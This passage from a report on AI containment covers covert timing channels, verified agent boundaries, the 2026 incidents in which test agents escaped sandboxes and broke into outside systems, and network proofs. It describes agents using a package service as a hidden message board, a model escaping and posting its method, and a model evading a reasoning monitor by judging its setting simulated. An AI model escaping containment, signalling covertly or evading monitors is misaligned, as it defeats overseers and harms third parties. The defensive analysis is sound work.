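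The most instructive case for cloud customers is AMD's recent server processors. In July 2025, AMD disclosed two timing flaws in older models and said that its newer Zen 5 design was not vulnerable to them. It has since corrected the claim about Zen 5. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), Google had already protected virtual machines from one another and the host from the virtual machines. Customers still had to install a fix inside each virtual machine and then stop and start it, because an ordinary reboot wasn't enough. Neither company reported any attacks, and Google rated the problem as medium.

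The provider's fix would have separated ten agents running in ten virtual machines, but a laboratory that ran all ten in one machine would have had to install the patches itself. The case also shows that a proof's assumptions can fail without any change to the code, since anyone who relied on AMD's statement would have been wrong for over a year.

Some flaws have no software fix. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) describes a leak in Chinese Loongson processors that a program can exploit from inside a container or virtual machine. Owners have to replace the hardware or turn off hyperthreading, a feature that lets two programs share a core at once.

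Confidential virtual machines are meant to keep a customer's data secret from whoever controls the server, including the cloud provider. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software can recover data from such machines on AMD processors. A second attack, Mior, also lets a rogue host change the machines' memory and forge the reports customers use to check what is running, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). A laboratory that keeps model weights on rented servers therefore still has to trust the provider to some extent.

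### Partition, flush and pad

Fixing known leaks gives no assurance about undiscovered ones. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) proposed a general defence in *Time Protection* and built it into an experimental version of seL4. Time protection aims to prevent one domain's activity from affecting another's speed. The kernel either divides each piece of shared hardware between domains or resets it when switching between them.

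It can divide the larger caches by choosing which pages of memory to give to each domain. A page can occupy only certain parts of the cache, known as its colour, and pages of different colours never compete for space. The number of colours is:

`colours = S / (w × P)`

Here S is the size of the cache, P is the size of a page, and w is the number of places in the cache where a given piece of memory can go. The team's x86 processor has a 256 KB second-level cache with w = 8, which gives 8 colours with 4 KB pages. Its 32 KB first-level data cache, also with w = 8, has only one colour, so the kernel can't divide it.

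The kernel has to flush what it can't divide, including first-level caches and predictors. Flushing creates a leak of its own, because it takes longer if the previous domain changed a lot of data that the processor now has to write back to memory. The kernel therefore waits for a fixed time before it starts the next domain:

`start of next domain = end of previous time slot + pad`

The pad has to be at least as long as the slowest possible switch. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the system's designer sets the pad separately for each domain.

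The kernel also acts as shared hardware, because its code and data occupy the cache. Ge and colleagues showed that one program could signal to another at 395 bits per second just by choosing which requests to make to the kernel. They gave each domain its own copy of the kernel, which made the leak negligible. They also stopped one domain's devices from interrupting another, because interrupt timing can carry a message.

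### What still leaks and what the protection costs

To measure a leak, the researchers had one program send random values and another record times. They then calculated the mutual information:

`M = H(T) − H(T | S)`

H(T) is the uncertainty about the measured time, and H(T | S) is the uncertainty that remains once the sent value is known. If the measured time doesn't depend on the sent value, M is zero. Real measurements contain noise, so the researchers also calculated M₀, the largest M that noise alone would plausibly produce. An M above M₀ indicates a leak.

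The table shows selected results from Ge and colleagues and from *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), which tested a RISC-V processor with a new instruction for flushing.

| Processor | Cache | Bits per attempt, unprotected | Protected | Noise limit M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x86 | first-level data | 4.0 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| x86 | second-level | 2.7 | 0.0505 | 0.0037 |
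| 32-bit Arm | first-level data | 2.0 | 0.0302 | 0.0397 |
| RISC-V with new instruction | first-level data | 1.6 | 0.0219 | 0.0278 |

The second-level cache on x86 still leaks 0.0505 bits per attempt. At 500 attempts a second, the rate in the shared-kernel test, that is about 25 bits a second, enough to send a 256-bit key in about ten seconds. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the prefetcher, which loads data the processor is likely to need. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 0.0064 bits per attempt, still slightly above the noise limit for that test.

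The performance overhead is modest. A protected switch between domains took about 30 microseconds on x86, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond slot, whereas flushing every cache took 271 microseconds. Most test programs slowed down by less than 2% when they had only half the colours. With padding and an attacker on the same core, the worst slowdown on x86 was 5.5%, and some programs on Arm ran faster because the attacker could no longer disturb their data.

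These results are limited because, to stop deliberate signalling, Ge and colleagues assume either a single core or cores that all switch to the same domain together. Otherwise, two programs on different cores can signal through their shared connection to memory, which the team thought current hardware probably couldn't prevent. On a server with dozens of cores, giving the whole machine to one domain at a time would waste much of it unless each domain had plenty of work.

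### The missing instruction

An operating system can flush only what the processor allows it to. Sison (2026) notes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that none of the x86 and Arm processors in the original tests could reset everything on a core. Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group behind this work, concludes on its *Time Protection* project page that complete protection is impossible on current hardware.

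The RISC-V instruction `fence.t` was designed to fill this gap. Its first version reset the caches and predictors already known to leak, but a small leak remained. The next version also reset other parts the designers had identified by hand, but a leak still appeared in some runs. The version that worked resets everything on the core except a short list of items that programs need to keep. Forgetting an item on that list causes a visible failure instead of a hidden leak, and the rule about permitted effects in the previous section has the same advantage.

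The instruction added 0.4% to the core's area and about 2% to running time at 1,000 switches a second. That core was simple, whereas server processors reorder instructions and keep much more hidden state. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) tried a version on a commercial design of the more complex kind. It closed the leaks they measured on the core and slowed programs by 1.0% on average at 100 switches a second. They had to add only one simple instruction, because the processor could already do the rest.

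Cost is therefore probably not why mainstream processors lack this feature. A RISC-V working group is considering it for the standard instruction set, but a laboratory that uses x86 or Arm servers can't add it.

### How far the proof has got

Proving time protection seems to require knowing the exact order in which a processor uses memory, which nobody outside the manufacturer knows. Buckley and colleagues avoid this by proving something about places instead of times. Let `touched(d)` be the set of all addresses that might be used while domain d runs. The central claim is:

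`touched(d) ⊆ partition(d)` for every domain d

If the condition holds, domain d can change only its own part of the divided caches, regardless of the order in which the processor executes instructions. The flush resets the hardware state that isn't divided, and the padding hides how long the flush took. The next domain therefore starts in the same state and at the same time, whatever d did.

*Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* had already given the first precise definition of time protection, with machine-checked proofs about a generic operating system. Buckley and colleagues' theorem applies to any kernel whose model is secure and tracks touched addresses, provided the hardware divides, flushes and pads as required.

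Nobody has yet proved that seL4 meets these conditions. Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026) reports that tracking the addresses changed the specification in more than 125 places where older proofs relied on nothing changing, and that at least 685 breakages remained after the first repairs. The team now fixes the set of addresses in advance and is working to prove that the kernel's references never point outside it. In September 2026, the proof for the abstract specification and its extension to the C code were both still in progress. Judging by the tests on seL4's theorems, language models could probably speed up the repair of old proofs.

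Even the finished proof would cover only one core and domains that never communicate. Sison's group is also working on one-way communication, which is difficult because if two domains share memory, the receiver's reads can change the cache in ways the sender can detect, leaking information back to the sender. Copying the data between separate areas closed this leak in tests but added 19 to 34% overhead per page.

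Another gap is that researchers currently choose the length of the pad from measurements, so a switch slower than any they measured could still leak information. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes a tool that can analyse the whole kernel's worst-case running time, but the tool's results aren't yet meaningful because they use placeholder values for the speed of the hardware.

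### Constant-time code and leakage contracts

Programmers can also protect a secret by making sure that the time their code takes doesn't depend on it. A simple password check stops at the first wrong character, so it takes longer when more of the password is right. A constant-time check always compares every character. The usual formal definition is:

`s ≈ t ⟹ trace(s) = trace(t)`

Here s and t differ only in the secret. The trace lists every branch the program takes, every address it uses, and the inputs to any instruction whose speed depends on them. The constant-timing proofs in Verified Garbage, the cryptography library described earlier, are of this general kind.

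Such proofs suit small routines that handle keys. They can't make an entire operating system constant-time, and the ordinary definition of constant-time doesn't cover the discarded work that Spectre exploits. The proofs also depend on the processor, since a new design might make some instruction's speed vary with its inputs.

A leakage contract addresses this by stating what a processor may reveal. If `contract(s)` is the permitted leakage when a program starts in state s, the processor has to satisfy:

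`contract(s) = contract(t) ⟹ observed(s) = observed(t)`

Programmers then prove that their code gives `contract(s) = contract(t)` whenever s and t differ only in a secret. Together, the two results imply that an attacker observes the same thing in both cases. A contract can include work that the processor discards, so it can cover Spectre too.

Someone still has to show that the chip obeys the contract. AMD's statement about Zen 5 was an informal promise of this kind, and it was wrong. A proof about the processor's design would be much better evidence, and the company PlanV plans to produce one for `fence.t`.

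### Rate limits and the assets they protect

A laboratory can also limit how fast data leaves its system, whatever channel the data takes inside. The time needed to send an asset is its size divided by the permitted rate. At 1,000 bits a second:

- a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second;
- a page of notes on a training method, with 3,000 characters, takes 24 seconds;
- a gigabyte of data takes about three months;
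- a terabyte of weights, or 8 × 10^12 bits, takes about 250 years.

The limit therefore protects weights and other very large files, but not keys, passwords, short commands or the main ideas behind a model. Keys and passwords are safer outside the sandbox.

The limit has to apply to the whole site. If 10,000 servers could each send 1,000 bits a second to the same thief, they could leak a terabyte of weights in about nine days. Compression also matters, but less: if the whole site were limited to 1,000 bits a second, stealing weights compressed to a quarter of that size would still take more than 60 years.

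A limit this low is practical only for some kinds of work. A model that writes 50 tokens a second, at four characters each, produces about 1,600 bits a second for a single user. An agent that returns a short patch after working for an hour could use a much lower rate.

### Accidental leaks and deliberate signals

Ge and colleagues treat the cloud and confinement as separate problems. A cloud customer wants to stop another customer on the same hardware from reading secrets through side channels. The provider doesn't try to stop two customers' machines from signalling to each other through covert channels, since both can use the internet. A confined model can't, so covert channels also matter for containment.

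| Defence | Accidental leaks between tenants | Deliberate signalling by a confined model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code | protects secrets that the code handles | no effect, because the model chooses what its own programs do |
| Leakage contract | lets programmers prove that code doesn't leak | helps only if the contract also guarantees flushing and partitioning |
| Time protection | closes most measured leaks | closes most measured leaks on one core, but not signals between cores |
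| Dedicated machine | removes other tenants | removes other tenants as receivers, but not the laboratory's own programs |
| Outgoing rate limit | protects large files, not keys | protects large files, not keys |

Dedicated machines deserve more attention from AI laboratories than from ordinary cloud customers. Ge and colleagues rule them out for public clouds because providers profit from keeping hardware busy. A laboratory can more easily accept some idle servers, and dedicated machines require no new processor or proof. The laboratory should also keep agents that handle secrets on different machines from programs with internet access, because a covert channel inside a computer is useful to an agent only if some program there can receive the message and pass it on.

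An agent on a separate machine could still encode information in the intervals between the messages it is allowed to send, and time protection inside the server wouldn't prevent that. A device at the boundary can remove this signal by sending messages of a fixed size on a fixed schedule, with dummy messages when the agent has nothing to send. The agent could also hide information in the wording of a permitted message. Restricting messages to a few fixed forms reduces how much it can hide, but also limits the work it can do.

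## A verified boundary around an AI agent

Some program has to enforce the limits a laboratory sets on an agent's files and messages. The agent program, which turns the model's text into actions, could do this. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that a small program of this kind follows a stated policy whatever the model outputs. They presented the work in May 2026 for a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

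The paper compares its method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity if the active controls fail. The proof likewise holds regardless of the model's training, honesty or ability.

### Typed actions and an arbitrary model

In this design, the model's text has no effect until a parser turns it into one of a few typed actions, such as reading the file at a given path or calling a given tool. The program checks each action against the policy, then either carries it out or does nothing.

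Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write conditions next to their code, and Dafny tries to prove them with automatic solvers. The model appears in the code as a function with no body. Because Dafny has no function body to analyze, it accepts a claim only if it holds for every action the function could return.

Suppose the policy lets an agent read files only in its workspace, `/work/project/`. The theorem then has this form:

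`the program reads path p ⟹ p starts with "/work/project/"` for every sequence of actions

The proof works like the one for the copying loop. The program keeps a record of the paths it has read. The record is empty at the start, so the claim holds then. Suppose it still holds after k actions. If the next action asks for a file in the workspace, the program reads it and adds its path, which satisfies the policy, to the record. If the action asks for a file outside the workspace, such as `/home/alice/keys.txt`, the program does nothing, so the record stays the same. In both cases the claim holds after k + 1 actions. The proof doesn't depend on why the model chose a path, so it covers a careless model, a model following instructions hidden in a web page, and a model trying to escape.

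Two more rules in the case study's policy restrict the agent to tools on an approved list and limit the number of steps it may take. Moon and Varshney proved that all three rules hold for a short abstract description, then used refinement to carry them over to a detailed model of the program.

An ordinary program with the right `if` statement would refuse the same requests. The proof adds a guarantee that no sequence of actions reaches a branch where the programmer forgot the check. This guarantee is more useful in a program with hundreds of branches than in one with four.

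### Effect exclusivity

The theorem is about events in a mathematical model. To conclude anything about real files, Moon and Varshney need an assumption they call effect exclusivity:

`the agent causes an outside effect ⟹ an event in the model represents it`

Every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the typed actions. Nobody has proved this, because it concerns everything underneath and around the verified program. For the file policy, the Python interpreter must pass on the path unchanged, the operating system must open the file the path is supposed to name, and no other code may give the agent another way to access files. If any of these conditions fails, the theorem is still true, but the agent may be able to read files outside its workspace.

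A verified agent program therefore needs a sandbox to close off other routes, and the sandbox needs a kernel or hypervisor that isolates it properly. Moon and Varshney recommend both kinds of protection, pointing to a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in April 2026 that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. A verified kernel such as seL4 would make effect exclusivity easier to believe, but seL4's proofs would not establish that property for the Python code running on it.

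Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, but the theorem assumes that the lower layers, including the kernel, are secure. If the kernel has a flaw, a more capable agent is more likely to find it. In a deployed system, the guarantees are therefore "independent of alignment", as the paper's subtitle puts it, only to the extent that those layers are secure.

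People also have to trust the policy, the parser, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. Dafny has no small proof checker like Lean's, so its users rely on a large verifier and its solvers.

### The PocketFlow case study

PocketFlow is a framework for building agent programs. It represents an agent as a graph of steps, and its main loop uses the action each step returns to choose the next one. The project's page, Pocket Flow, gives the framework's size as 100 lines.

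Moon and Varshney verified a Dafny version of this loop with four kinds of action. Dafny's compiler produced the Python program that runs, so the theorem doesn't cover PocketFlow's original 100 lines. They tested the compiled program with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

The proof consists of six Dafny modules. The paper doesn't give line counts for the specification or the proof, so the effort can't be compared with seL4's. Dafny checked each path through an agent in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, which suggests the proofs are short.

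AI agents produced the specification, the model of the program and the proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the writing and repaired failed proofs. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two example agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens.

### Guarding against trivial specifications

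A language model that has seen a program may write a specification that merely describes what the program does. Proving it would be pointless, because every program satisfies a description of itself. Moon and Varshney therefore use an "information barrier". The agent that writes the safety property sees the list of typed actions and a fixed template, but not the code. Later agents see the code but can't change the property.

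The result then has to pass three tests:

1. Dafny must accept the files as well formed within 30 seconds.
2. The process removes most of the proof's content, and what remains must fail to verify. If it still passed, the specification would require almost nothing.
3. A language model adds a plausible mistake to the proof file, and this version must fail too.

All four runs passed, but one produced a rule that was trivially true. Moon and Varshney had run the process both with and without the barrier to measure its effect. The template had places to record file reads and tool calls, but none for documents. With the barrier, the writing agent recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule about approved tools became a rule about approved documents. Without it, the agent treated documents as separate from tool calls and left the list of tool calls empty. An empty list contains no unapproved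 tool calls, so the proof succeeded even though nothing in it restricted which documents the agent could read.

The three tests missed this because they check a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose another test, which would confirm that each list in the safety property can contain something. The barrier helped in this case, but two example agents are too few to show how often it would. Even with the better specification, a careful reader has to realise that "tool call" means "document".

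### What a permitted action can do

According to the paper, the method covers only properties that can be stated in terms of actions, their arguments, the resulting events and the program's state. It does not cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation. If the policy lets an agent email a customer, the agent can lie in that email. An agent with permission to edit a program can also damage it without breaking any rule.

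Shrinking the message can reduce the first problem. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes an agent program developed at Amazon in which one agent can have another read an untrusted web page. The second agent has no access to files or the network, and it may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, as long as timing and failures convey no other information. A hostile page can still cause a wrong answer, but it can't pass instructions to the first agent.

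Revising a policy can also introduce errors, even when the change seems only to loosen it. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example with two files, A and B, and two permissions that the program tries in order. The first permission allows one deletion of B and the second allows one deletion of A, so an agent can delete A and then B. Suppose someone widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up the first permission and leaves none for B, which blocks a legitimate task. The agent can also delete A twice, which the old policy prohibited.

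Agenra checks such revisions with proofs in Lean. In a test with 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that kept existing tasks working and none of the 30 that didn't. An approved revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two keeps every old task working but also permits a second email. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the program can enforce only the rules people have written.

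### From four actions to a shell

LangChain, a popular framework that Moon and Varshney name as a next target, has about 405,000 lines of code by the PocketFlow project's count, roughly 4,000 times as many as PocketFlow. The difference in size may matter less than it seems, because Amazon's isolation engine showed that developers can move the important checks into a small component and verify only that component, and because AI can now write very long proofs.

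The range of actions an agent needs matters more, and the approach already works well for agents that need only a few. *LEANGUARD* (2026) places a policy checked in Lean between small models and their tools. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. The guarded agents made none, and their success rate didn't change significantly.

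Coding agents usually have a shell, through which they can run almost any command. Moon and Varshney concede that a framework that includes a shell can guarantee no more than the shell itself does. In an example from *ActPlane* (2026), a check on tool calls misses a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier.

L3M is the best evidence so far on what happens without a shell. It is a full agent program written in Lean, and it supports files, version control, network access and teams of agents. Each operation requires a token that sets its limits, such as the folders an agent may change or the sites it may contact. Among other things, Eisenach and colleagues proved that a file tool can't name a path that leads out of the agent's folders, and that a new agent never starts with more authority than the agent that created it.

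These theorems cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks work together, but they have no theorem about a whole session, and they trust the Linux kernel, the Lean compiler and several other programs. Even closely related checks are easy to combine incorrectly. For example, an agent in a team can have permissions beyond those recorded for the first agent, because each new agent also gets access to its creator's own branches, which that record doesn't list. A proof in Lean confirms this, and the correct theorem has to allow for those branches.

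Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. All versions used Claude Opus 5. In the most restricted version, every tool was either reversible or limited in advance by a token.

| Agent program | Tools | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | shell, no permission checks | 59.5% |
| L3M | shell, no review | 41.7% |
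| L3M | shell, with a second model reviewing commands | 40.5% or 43.2%, depending on how disputes ended |
| L3M | no shell | 27.0% |

Removing the shell reduced the number of solved tasks by about a third. That figure is rough because there were so few tasks, and the developers hadn't yet tuned L3M, which probably explains much of the gap between it and Claude Code. Still, a laboratory that gave its coding agents only narrow actions would currently get less work finished, and developers under pressure to deliver would be tempted to restore the shell.

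*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google, describes a system that lets an agent use a shell but checks what each command does. The system runs the command on a temporary layer over the agent's files and holds back its network requests. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as copying or uploading a file. A policy engine written in Lean then determines whether the system makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests, or discards both.

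The engine also tracks where sensitive data has gone. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report to a public site. It then copies a confidential inventory into the report and tries to upload it again with the same command. Copying the inventory marked the report as sensitive, so Tether refuses the second upload. Because the policy is written in Lean, policy writers can prove, for example, that it never allows network access after a sensitive file has been read.

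On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. That scope excluded attacks that break no rule about data or permissions. It also excluded runs involving systems that Tether can't trace in detail, such as databases, although Tether can block all access to them.

The policy engine needs an accurate account of what each command did, but the step that produces this account is unproven. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation into abstract actions with fuzzing, and designed it to be conservative. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the data as having moved between them. The researchers also trust the kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy, and exclude sandbox escapes from their scope. Tether can therefore handle a far wider range of agent behaviour than the PocketFlow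 proof, but effect exclusivity is still an assumption about unverified software, most of it in the operating system.

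## The test-environment breaches of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories got out of their test environments, and some broke into other organisations' systems. Most of the tests measured how well a model can attack computers, so the laboratories had switched off safeguards that their released models have. Their accounts of what went wrong let readers assess, case by case, whether verified isolation software would have helped.

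### Claude Mythos Preview in April

In the April case, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape its sandbox and message the researcher running the test, according to the model's system card. The model did both, then posted its method on several public websites without being told to. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) dates the exercise to April 7 and relies on Anthropic's report and secondary accounts. Anthropic called the escape a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit" but did not say which flaw the model had used.

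Some secondary accounts guessed that it was an integer overflow, the kind of flaw that made Lean's runtime reserve too little memory. Blain treats this guess as unverified and analyses that class of flaw instead of the escape itself. Suppose a program reserves memory for n items of 16 bytes each and stores the total in 32 bits. If the program first checks that n is at most 2^28 − 1, the total always fits:

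`16 × n ≤ 16 × (2^28 − 1) = 2^32 − 16 < 2^32`

COBALT, Blain's tool, uses an automatic solver to look for such mistakes in C and C++ code and to confirm that a fix like this one works for every n. It found one in a widely used cryptographic library, whose developers confirmed and fixed it. But the solver examines small extracts of the code, so it may miss a check elsewhere in the program that already prevents the problem.

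This is decent evidence that solvers can find some flaws in the kind of code used to build sandboxes. It doesn't show whether COBALT would have found the flaw Mythos used. Blain nevertheless lists the lack of formal analysis among the causes of the escape, which goes too far because the flaw isn't public.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

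Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By July 19, they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own tests until July 20. OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt separately spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and report on that work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

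The agents worked in containers without direct internet access. To install software, they could use an internal service that fetched packages from the internet. This service had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, and it became the agents' main way out.

Credentials were a second weakness. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the package service, and in May the agents began using it to leave one another messages, without exploiting any flaw. In July, they also found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet.

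OpenAI reports that the isolation around the containers also failed on July 9, when two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. Formally verifying the isolation software might have prevented this, if a flaw in that software was the cause. It would not have prevented the break-in, because other agents had reached the internet through the package service the day before, and some had done so as early as May 26. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of the two agents from connecting to the internet directly, but it then got out through the package service too.

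Staff also had chances to stop the agents earlier. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents using the package service as a message board. They let the test continue. After the service broke down on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaw it had found and resumed testing on July 7. A day later, agents were using a different flaw. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

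The test itself made matters worse because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An agent that can't find a legitimate solution has more reason to look for an illegitimate one, so removing impossible tasks is an easy precaution.

### Internet access left open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January. All four happened in environments built by the security company Irregular. Anthropic reviewed the first three with Irregular and has agreed to let METR investigate all four.

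The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during a test and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service (Reuters in The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's and not a sandbox escape (quoted in The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity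 testing*, 2026). Meta would not give NPR more details about what the model did (WUWM, 2026), but told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

A verified hypervisor such as Amazon's would have made no difference in these cases. It would have kept the virtual machines' memory apart but still passed their traffic to the internet, because the settings allowed it.

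The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access deliberately, not through a configuration mistake. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test. AISI investigated and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs.

### What a proof would have covered

The table sorts the failures by kind. OpenAI appears three times because its agents took advantage of several weaknesses.

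| Kind of failure | Where | Does a proof about the isolation software cover it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| not disclosed | Claude Mythos Preview | unknown | unknown |
| loss of isolation between a sandbox and its host | OpenAI | only if the isolation code was at fault | a separate virtual machine for each agent |
| available credential | OpenAI | no | separate credentials with few rights, kept outside the sandbox |
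| permitted route that led further than intended | OpenAI, AISI | no | services with no internet connection of their own; monitoring that can stop a run |
| wrong configuration | Anthropic, Meta | no | an automatic check before every run |

Blain reads these events as showing that laboratories must prove their isolation software correct before they put a model inside it. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in several systems within weeks, which gives this view some support. A laboratory can't expect unverified isolation code to stay secure for long against thousands of attempts by such models.

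The other reading is that the failures were in configuration and access rights, to which engineers rarely apply proofs. The evidence from 2026 favours this reading. A perfect hypervisor would not have changed the outcome of any case with a known cause. Anthropic also searched recent tests of its unreleased models in its own sandboxes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that no model had broken through the sandbox boundary, but that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a breach of outside systems.

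These cases may understate the value of formally verified isolation, though, because an agent that can connect to the internet doesn't need to attack a hypervisor. As laboratories correct their settings, flaws in the isolation code will matter more. Both companies seem to expect this. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, and Anthropic has its unreleased models try to break out of its virtualisation software so it can fix the flaws they find.

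In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) cites the breaches to support a call for public, standardised tests of AI models that include formal checks. Such tests could show how a model tends to behave, but they wouldn't contain it. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

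Better-behaved models would help, but current models are not yet reliable enough to replace containment. When Anthropic recreated features of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time. Monitoring has weaknesses too. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A closed network connection blocks traffic regardless of what the model believes.

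### Proofs about permissions and networks

Computers can check permissions and network settings mathematically, and Amazon has done so for years. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), Backes and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool that turns an access policy into a logical formula. A solver can then compare the policy P with a stricter rule Q that it is supposed to respect:

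`P allows r ⟹ Q allows r` for every request r

If P allows a request that Q forbids, the solver finds one. For example, Q might say that agents can download packages but never store anything. If P gives agents full rights to the package service, the solver returns a request to store a file. A check like this could have warned OpenAI about its agents' first message board, although someone would have had to translate the package service's permission rules into logic. The check would not have been enough by itself, because after OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs in early July, the agents soon built another message board without it.

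A second tool, Tiros, works on networks. Backes and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Reachability Analysis for AWS-Based Networks*. It works out from the configuration which machines can reach which others, without sending any traffic. If `link(a, b)` means that the settings let a connect to b, then a can reach c in either of two ways:

`reach(a, c)` if `link(a, c)`, or if `reach(a, b)` and `link(b, c)` for some b

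In a sealed test, `reach(sandbox, internet)` must be false. The sandbox in Irregular's environments had a direct link to the internet, so this check would have failed immediately. A simpler test would probably have revealed the link too, such as trying to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox. A formal proof is more useful in a large network, where nobody can try every route.

OpenAI's network was of this harder kind. The sandbox had a link to the package service, and the package service had a link to the internet, so `reach(sandbox, internet)` was true. But an engineer could reasonably have argued that the service only fetched packages and left its internet link out of the model, and the check would have passed. For the check to be useful against a capable agent, engineers have to assume that any service the agent can talk to will forward any of the agent's traffic. A sealed test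 then can't use a package service with its own internet connection unless the operator proves that it forwards only packages. Otherwise, the operator has to cut the service off from the internet and bring packages in separately. OpenAI's new rules follow the same logic. They forbid high-risk jobs from accessing the internet, directly or indirectly, except through a restricted service that keeps copies of web content.

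These proofs hold only if the description of the network matches the real one, and somebody has to repeat the check whenever a setting changes. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every test, though it doesn't require a formal proof.

People also have to agree on the rule. Anthropic attributes the open connections to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and a tool can't detect violations of a rule nobody has given it. Even an agreed rule can permit too much. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, a trade article, describes a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in which the network blocked most of the web but allowed GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the sandbox could maintain its software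 packages. The answers to the test were also on GitHub, and the model read them. The network would still have passed a formal check, because it allowed only the sites on the list.

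## RAND's design for a secure inference data centre

OpenAI's agents got out through a service that existed only because they needed new software. A data centre whose software never changed could do without such a service. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a facility of this kind. It would be used only for inference (running a trained model to answer requests), with training done elsewhere.

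RAND aims for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that Nevo and colleagues defined in 2024, each corresponding to a class of attacker. The third class is persistent groups outside governments, the fourth is leading institutions with strong cyber capabilities, and the fifth is states that put very large resources into an operation. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), no commercial security company can fully simulate an attack by the fifth class. A laboratory therefore can't show that it has reached Level 5 just by hiring people to attack it, which makes proofs more attractive.

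### Realms and one-way links

RAND divides the facility into partitions, or realms, and joins them with data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction. An example is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No software flaw or wrong setting can reverse the flow, because the hardware needed to send data back isn't there. In the notation used for Amazon's network tool, `link(a, b)` is true and `link(b, a)` is false, whatever the configuration.

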